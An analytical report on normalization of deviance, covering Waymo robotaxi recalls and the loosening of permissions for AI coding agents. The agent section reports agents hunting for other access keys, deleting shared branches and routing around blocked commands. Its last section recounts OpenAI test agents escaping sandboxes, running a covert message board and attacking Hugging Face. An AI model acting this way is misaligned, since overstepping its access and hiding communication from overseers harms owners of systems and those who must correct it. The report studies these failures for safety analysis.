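| August–October 2025 | New driving software reaches the fleet | Cars pass stopped school buses; federal investigation opens |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides begin in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area; California greatly enlarges the permit area | Waymo installs a school-bus fix |
| December 2025–January 2026 | — | School-bus recall, then more violations; cars block San Francisco streets in a power cut; a car hits a child in Santa Monica |
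| April–May 2026 | Service now includes San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Nashville | Cars enter flood water and freeway construction zones; flood recall; Waymo suspends service in six cities and pauses freeway rides |
| June–July 2026 | Cars return to freeways | Construction-zone recall |
| August–September 2026 | Larger service area in California; Denver, San Diego and Tampa open | — |
| October 2026 | More coverage in five areas | Cars enter closed freeway lanes again |
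| November 2026 | — | New federal school-bus inquiry; California bars Waymo from freeways; two more recalls; flooding stops Bay Area service |
| December 2026 | Teenagers in six more cities can ride without an adult | — |

### Passing stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing a stop signal, such as flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo cars began driving past such buses after a software release on 20 August 2025, according to the company's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

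The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. On 2 December a separate Safety Board considered the problem and how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

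The August software may not explain every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations between May 2025 and late January 2026. Any violations before 20 August would have had another cause. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it thought similar incidents had likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

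In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations and told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. The district asked Waymo to stop running cars while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the request and received at least four more violations after the November fix, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

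One of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that leaves the probable cause open.

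The November fix was meant for cars that wrongly decided to move out of a bus's way. In January the car stopped correctly but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, so an engineer could reasonably record a new fault. From the school district's point of view, a Waymo had again passed a bus while children were boarding. Koopman had suggested that Cruise could have prevented its dragging accident by making the car wait for a remote worker's approval, but the January incident in Austin shows that this safeguard can fail.

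NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA did not publish the total and that opening an inquiry is not a finding against the company.

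Most of the incidents came after the fix, so violations continued, but they could have become much rarer. Only 56 days passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout, while almost a year passed between the end of the rollout and the new inquiry. If incidents had continued at a constant rate throughout, about 86 per cent would have come after the fix.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That would be an improvement, though schools were closed for part of that time. A car can also pass a bus without receiving a citation, as the first one did in September 2025.

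Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, has said the company is confident it does better around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents involved a collision. That comparison measures Waymo against human drivers instead of the law, which requires every driver to stop. A company can break the law less often than human drivers and still break it regularly. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people pass buses illegally, but it still ordered the recall.

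The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the violations were safe. By January Waymo had about two dozen violations in Austin, too few to rule out a substantial risk of a collision each time, just as 24 safe flights were too few to rule out a substantial risk for the shuttle. The true risk is probably far lower because the cars could still detect and brake for people while passing a bus, but that estimate is based on how the cars work rather than on the number of violations without a collision.

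### Driving into flood water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

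The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when they were likely to flood. These changes made a car less likely to meet deep water, but they didn't change what it would do there. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars. In May, NHTSA told Waymo that the company had not yet supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Meanwhile, Electrek (2026) reported that Waymo was expected to resume service in San Antonio after reviewing its flood monitoring and safety procedures.

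About a month after Waymo introduced the April restriction, its cars drove into floods again. During storms in Atlanta in May, one stalled with water almost up to its headlights. On 20 May, another drove through flooded roads several times and left its passenger, local journalist Rachael Knudsen, stranded. Either the restriction hadn't worked, or it was too narrow because Waymo had limited it to faster roads.

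Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. When it spoke to AccuWeather, it had already resumed service in some of them but was still working on further software safeguards. Reopening after a storm isn't necessarily careless, but a few days of good weather can't show how the cars will cope with the next storm.

The next well-documented test came in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down before the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. The precautions may have kept many other cars out of the water, but seven months after the accident in San Antonio, they depended on people judging correctly when to take the cars off the road.

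### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks on freeways, where it had begun carrying passengers in November 2025. In six incidents on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

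On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. This time the committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later.

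The new software recognized roadworks better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the return began on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The dates may differ because the cars drove without passengers at first.

*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that eight Waymo cars failed to recognize closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone three days later. Also that month, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to overtake police cars that were holding back freeway traffic so that debris could be cleared, and several officers had to block its path.

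California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the construction zone incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then also stopped freeway service in other states. On 20 November, it announced another recall for closed lanes, but the remedy was still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

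The other recall announced that day followed a collision in May. A police officer directing traffic had signalled a Waymo to stop, and the software recognized the signal and stopped the car. When passing vehicles hid the officer from view, the software no longer obeyed the signal, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

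### Repeated faults and repeated repairs

Bauranov argues that repeated accidents of the same kind are a bigger problem for the robotaxi industry than accidents themselves. Eight months after the Cruise dragging, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier caught on the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles. Both companies had programmed their cars to move after a collision when stopping would have been safer. Bauranov writes that aviation regulators can order every airline to deal with a danger that one airline has discovered, but NHTSA has no such power over robotaxi companies.

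Bauranov's goal of "zero repeats" is demanding for a company that provides half a million rides a week. Even if a repair prevents 99 per cent of a fault's occurrences, a fleet that large may produce another within months. But he is right to count repeats of the same behaviour as well as repeats of the same cause. A company that looks only for the same software error could treat each Waymo incident at a school bus as a new problem and miss the pattern.

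Waymo's supporters can cite the same documents as evidence that the company takes faults seriously. It found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, although nobody had issued a citation. It restricted its cars within hours of the San Antonio flood and within a day of the May freeway incidents, whereas NASA waived its O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row. Waymo's engineers also tried to correct the cars' behaviour, while NASA had come to treat foam loss as a tile-repair issue.

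Waymo meets the first two conditions for normalization of deviance because it had legal and technical standards and noticed when its cars failed to meet them. There is some evidence for the third. The committee ordered the school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 but left the cars running while engineers validated and installed it, and the last of the 12 citations came on 14 November. Waymo also turned down Austin's request to keep its cars away during school travel times. These decisions suggest that someone considered the remaining risk acceptable for a while.

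The comparison with NASA fails on the fourth condition. Waymo tightened its restrictions after each failure on the freeways. With eroded O-rings, NASA used one accepted violation as the limit for judging the next, and the public documents do not show Waymo's committees doing the same. Minutes of their meetings might show otherwise, but the filings fit repeated, incomplete repairs better than a gradually loosening standard.

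An incomplete repair may make a fault rarer and still leave more people exposed to danger if the service grows faster than the fault rate falls. Waymo enlarged its service area in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and opened three more cities in September. There may have been good evidence for each expansion, but there is no requirement in the recall filings that Waymo correct one fault before expanding elsewhere.

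Waymo also decided for itself when its cars could return to the freeways in the summer. Under California's ban, by contrast, the company has to convince the department that its corrections work. Rules adopted in April 2026 gave the department the power to impose such restrictions on a driverless fleet. A regulator can also make mistakes, but it has less to lose from a delay than Waymo does.

### How a low crash rate can hide a growing risk

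Waymo says its cars have 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. CBS News attributed these figures to the company and gave no mileage or margin of error. Such percentages are less certain when they are based on fewer crashes. For example, a 91 per cent reduction could mean two crashes where human drivers would have had 22, or nine where they would have had 100. If the human figures are exact and crashes happen independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 67 to 99 per cent in the first case and 83 to 96 per cent in the second.

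Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate is above or below the national one. Waymo had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 with two fatalities, or one per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 for all American road traffic in 2025. With only two deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 0.12 to 3.6 per 100 million miles. Its record is compatible with a rate anywhere from about a ninth of the national one to more than three times as high. The national figure also includes roads and weather that Waymo's cars avoid.

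The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently analysed federal data and found that Waymo's overall crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more of them on the road. The rate should matter most to a passenger deciding whether to take a ride, but the total matters more to fire departments and road crews because they may have to deal with every incident.

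But even a reliable average is a poor measure of one rare hazard. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes a year, one of them involving flood water, on roads where human drivers would have had 100. The company then expands into cities with more sudden storms, and the expected number of flood crashes rises from one to four. The total rises to 23, which makes the fleet 77 per cent safer than human drivers, down from 80 per cent. Chance alone would often change the yearly total by four or five crashes, so nobody could tell from the average that the danger from floods had quadrupled.

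Many of Waymo's faults would not appear in that total. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't cover near misses, as Bauranov points out, and Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane or school-bus faults. To tell whether these faults are becoming more common, a regulator needs to compare them with the number of closed lanes or stopped buses the cars encounter. Peña has said that Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. Regulators would learn more about this hazard from an exact number, published with a record of every violation, than from another 100 million miles of crash data.

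The Santa Monica accident shows another limit of comparisons with human drivers. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road near her school from behind a stopped vehicle. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Blad reported that Waymo said its peer-reviewed model showed an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is a strong defence of the car's braking, but it doesn't address how the car should behave near a school at that time of day, which NHTSA is also investigating. A cautious driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

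### Tesla's missing descriptions

Tesla has taken the human safety monitors out of some of its robotaxis. Uber similarly removed a safeguard when it took away its second operator. Crash reports from before and after Tesla's change could help show whether the monitors had been preventing collisions but, according to Bauranov, Tesla's incident summaries in NHTSA's database are redacted. Without the summaries, outsiders can't tell whether a monitor tried to intervene or what the car was doing when it crashed. They would also need to know how many miles the cars drove with and without a monitor. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's newer Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reported. That is far too soon for crash data to show a trend.

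## How users and companies loosen the permissions of AI agents

The best evidence on how AI agents gain new permissions comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, because the companies that make them can count how often users click to approve an action. Much of this evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people trusting the product, so its figures are more convincing where outsiders have found similar results.

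### From single approvals to overnight runs

When a coding agent asks for confirmation, the user can approve the proposed action without giving a reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default in which the agent asked before every file change and command, so users could not leave a large job unattended. Willison says this way of working demands constant attention. After a few dozen harmless requests, the user has some evidence that most requests are safe and strongly wants to stop being interrupted.

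The user can then approve a whole category of commands by choosing "don't ask again" or writing a standing rule. A narrow rule might let the agent format code, while a broad one might let it run any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, the broad rule allows nearly everything. The rule stays in a settings file with no test result attached, and the user no longer sees the requests it covers. Many people set up broad rules for convenience, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

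Standing rules for commands are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written one by June 2026. It also reports that 5 per cent allow every command and another 43 per cent have rules for languages such as Python that have nearly the same effect. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so the proportion who had given the agent almost complete freedom could be 48 per cent or about 24 per cent.

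With full auto-approval, the user sees the agent's progress and results but no permission requests. The Claude Code setting for this has "dangerously" in its name, which warns people who turn it on. A quarter of interactive sessions start with full auto-approval. People usually turn it on because they have had a run of good results, and one person can do so without writing down why.

Broader credentials let an agent act in more places. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps. The user grants access because it would make the agent more helpful, but that is not evidence that the agent would be safe. The email provider may record the grant, but that record shows only what the agent can access.

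An agent can also get access that nobody meant to give it. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it. Another agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. An agent's operating envelope therefore includes any key it can find, as well as the keys its user gave it.

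In an unattended run, the user sees only the finished work. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that checking each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. At the company Nuro, for example, research agents work overnight and deliver code for review in the morning. Their good work on previous mornings is the reason for letting them run again. Starting a long job is ordinary use of the product, so there may be no settings change or safety decision to record.

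### Rehberger's argument about attacks that have not happened

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who applied normalization of deviance to AI in December 2025, is especially worried about prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's.

Willison quotes Rehberger's argument that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet vendors let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so vendors and their customers gradually relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

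Treating a year of uneventful use as evidence that an agent is secure is a worse mistake than treating the shuttle's 24 safe flights as evidence that it was safe. Each of those flights at least tested the O-rings, whereas the agent may not have been attacked at all during the year. Attackers may also wait until an agent has permissions worth exploiting.

Someone has to attack an agent to find out whether it can resist. Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to test agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated check on their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent succeeded when the agent had full access and nearly 6 per cent when an automated reviewer was on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, which may have changed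 the second figure.

A model that resisted all 720 attempts may still be vulnerable. If the attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for the shuttle would put the highest plausible success rate for attacks at about 0.4 per cent. But ten attempts at one scenario will often end the same way, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4 per cent. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune new ones against the current model.

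Willison shares Rehberger's worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before a headline-making attack causes serious economic harm. In *2025*, a review of the year, Willison (2025) says he runs agents with automatic confirmation all the time although he knows the risks. This has not harmed him yet, he writes, "and that's the problem". He does distinguish running agents on a personal computer from running them on a vendor's servers, where they have no personal computer to damage.

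In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reads every line an agent writes, even for software that other people will depend on. He compares this to managing engineers at a large company, where he would use another team's software without reading its code unless something broke. The comparison makes him uncomfortable because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He sees an element of normalization of deviance in this, since each time the agent writes good code without his review, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

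Willison doesn't fit Vaughan's theory well. NASA's managers sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe to fly, while he admits that what he does is risky and does it anyway. He is also one person setting his own rules. Rehberger's claim about vendors is closer to Vaughan's theory because it concerns what organizations come to believe. But showing that a vendor meets all four conditions for normalization of deviance would require its internal records.

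### How behaviour changes with experience

Experienced users give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, and the share rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

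The rise in auto-approval may overstate how much individuals changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Some new users also presumably wanted auto-approval all along but took a while to find the setting.

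The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or attempted bigger jobs.

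*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, the research arm of a software vendor, used data from companies whose developers run Claude Code. It found that people were active for at most 30 per cent of the time in 83 per cent of the longest turns and 9 per cent of ordinary ones. Turn length alone explains some of that difference, because five minutes of typing is half of a ten-minute turn but a twentieth of a 100-minute one. Long turns can also involve little work, as when one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

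### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article. An earlier article gave 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users have stopped reading the requests, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger. The approval rate also excludes users who have turned the requests off.

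Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command from an AI agent. It gave a coding task to 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced one of the agent's requests to run a command with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

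The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers might be more careful with a real project. Low stakes make it harder to explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start. However, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster clickers to begin with. The decline fits what Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, predicts in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He says that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to nurses who hear too many false alarms.

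Some evidence also comes from outside the companies that sell agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, 73 per cent of whom knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. After adjusting for how much people used agents, the odds of approving actions without close review were about 2.8 times as high among those who knew of one as among those who did not, though the size of the difference is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Developers working on safety-critical software reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

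The survey relies on self-reports and cannot establish causation. But it gives reason to doubt that publicizing incidents will be enough to make users careful, because many of these developers had heard the warnings and were clicking yes anyway, much as Willison does.

### Carelessness or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic interprets its February data as evidence that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. Someone who watches the whole job this way may supervise it better than someone who clicks through a hundred requests. Data from Anthropic's own employees provides some support, since it is reasonable to check an agent less if it is doing better work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate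 on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Programmers have other ways to catch an agent's mistakes besides permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which is based on interviews with developers, identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who neglects permission requests might be diligent about another kind of oversight.

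The interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. When Claude classified half a million of them, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have done that. The rate per turn can also mislead if experienced users have longer turns. If a beginner interrupts 5 per cent of one-minute turns and an expert interrupts 9 per cent of three-minute turns, the beginner steps in once every 20 minutes of the agent's work and the expert once every 33.

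Reviewing the result works well for code, which people can read and test before anyone uses it. But an action can leak a password or delete a database before anyone reviews the result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers had relaxed the check that protects everything the agent can reach besides their code.

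Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions made up 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions it sampled from software built on its models. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions an agent takes cannot be undone, and a user who supervises well has to notice those eight in time to stop them.

The existing figures fit both explanations because they count clicks and interruptions without showing whether anyone stopped a harmful action. Other measurements could separate them:

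| What to measure | Result if users are growing careless | Result if users are monitoring instead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless imitations of dangerous actions, inserted during auto-approved work | Experienced users stop fewer than beginners | They stop at least as many |
| Time from a harmful action to the interruption | Too long to limit the damage | Short enough to limit it |
| Settings for different jobs | The same for a toy project and a live service | Tighter where damage would be permanent |
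| Settings after a close call | Unchanged | Tighter, at least until someone fixes the cause |

Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, because comparing beginners with veterans confuses the effects of experience with differences in who keeps using an agent. Current evidence for carelessness as an explanation is stronger for individual approvals, where an experiment and an independent survey agree. Monitoring may still make up for some of the lost scrutiny, particularly in programming, but nobody has shown that it catches the dangerous actions users were previously asked to approve.

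### How an agent came to delete shared work

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a database in live use. It is unclear from the published account whether the attempt did any damage. A better-documented entry involves a shared code server, which holds work that a whole team may depend on, though it isn't a live service.

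A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same software. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic blames a misinterpreted instruction and an agent that was too eager to help.

The misunderstanding could do harm only because the agent had a login that could delete branches from the server. The login was probably the user's own, since developers commonly have that permission and coding agents commonly run with their user's access. If so, someone had given the permission to a developer, perhaps years earlier, on the grounds that a developer would know which of the team's branches mattered, and nobody had ever decided that an agent should have it.

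The command also had to get past the approval step, and Anthropic doesn't say how it did. The user may have seen the request and clicked yes, which would mean the safeguard was in place but failed. A standing rule may have allowed the command because earlier ones of the same type had been harmless. Or the user may have turned off approval requests altogether. Each of these would call for a different remedy. Only the settings and approval history from before the accident could show which one happened, so an incident report that omits them can't explain why the agent was allowed to run the command.

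Amazon tries to keep part of that history by giving each agent its own identity, so that its logs distinguish an agent acting on an employee's behalf from the employee. Brandwine also describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and rebuilding it. Refusing permission to delete isn't enough, because the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. A team could therefore block the delete command, then months later give the agent a more powerful login for an unrelated job without noticing that the agent could use it to delete the database.

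Anthropic used cases like the deleted branches to design and test a system for blocking such actions, whereas NASA came to accept foam strikes on the shuttle. Without the agent's earlier permission history, the case is better evidence of unreviewed access than of normalized deviance.

### A new default compared with old habits

The blocking system, called auto mode, uses a second AI model to check actions that could do damage. It allows safe ones and blocks risky ones, usually without asking the user. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. Cursor, which sells a rival coding agent, has a similar reviewer that blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks. About 7 per cent of chats that use the reviewer are interrupted.

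Anthropic's decision, unlike a user's click, came with published evidence. The 1,053 testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This second comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

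Whether auto mode is safer depends on what it is compared with. Under the original arrangement, a person was supposed to consider every action. In practice people mostly click yes, and compared with that, which is the baseline Anthropic used, auto mode is clearly safer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that switching is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the system let through 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

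It is sensible to compare a safeguard with what people actually do, because a standard that almost nobody meets protects few people. But the comparison shows only which arrangement is safer. Auto mode missed roughly one in nine of the testers' dangerous commands. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If each new default only has to be safer than the habits formed under the last one, the standard can loosen as it did at NASA, even if every comparison is honest.

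On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The company says its tests helped to strengthen the system across all its products, but the figures it published are for Claude Code. In a February study, Anthropic had warned that programming is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the results before releasing them. People often can't do this when an agent sends emails or manages accounts, so the evidence from coding doesn't validate auto mode for that work.

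## Early signs around the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got out of their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents evading the same restrictions in late May, late June and early July. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days.

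The fullest source is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI released a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from advanced AI.

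The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for improvement. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. The evidence about what OpenAI's managers knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

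### Signals in May and June

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. For many tasks, it cuts off their internet access and intends each agent to work alone. The agents could still install software from an internal server, which had a limited internet connection for fetching packages.

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

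The team may not have found the behaviour very alarming. OpenAI says that cheating by agents is a common problem in training and that it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has found. An agent that goes online to look for an answer could seem like another example of this, much as a damaged O-ring did not stand out on a shuttle that had anomalies on every mission.

Unlike an O-ring, a model in training can learn from a fault that its developers leave unfixed. The model that later led the attack was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI trains such models partly by rewarding successful results, so an agent that succeeds by breaking the rules becomes more likely to break them again. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents,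 had risen sharply as training went on. Leaving the problem alone in May might therefore have made the later model more dangerous.

A second signal came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to the server. A security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's internal network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also recognized that the agents were using the server as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

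OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the responders may have thought the agents were doing their assigned task. However, ExploitGym assigns each agent a particular program to attack, and OpenAI's own server was not one of these targets.

### Repairs, a restart and an attack

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other evidence that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, rebuilt the server and reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July.

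OpenAI treated the outage as a security fault to be repaired. NASA had similarly treated its foam anomalies as resolved once technicians had mended the tiles. OpenAI's repair went further by blocking the route the agents had used, but it didn't address why they were attacking the server. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents on the same kind of task, some of which ran for several days. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started.

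OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. Yet the people who answered the June alert had identified the board eight days before the outage investigation began, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's shorter account mentions the May sighting but leaves out the June alert. It is more self-critical than the technical report in saying that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only "could have". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

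By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

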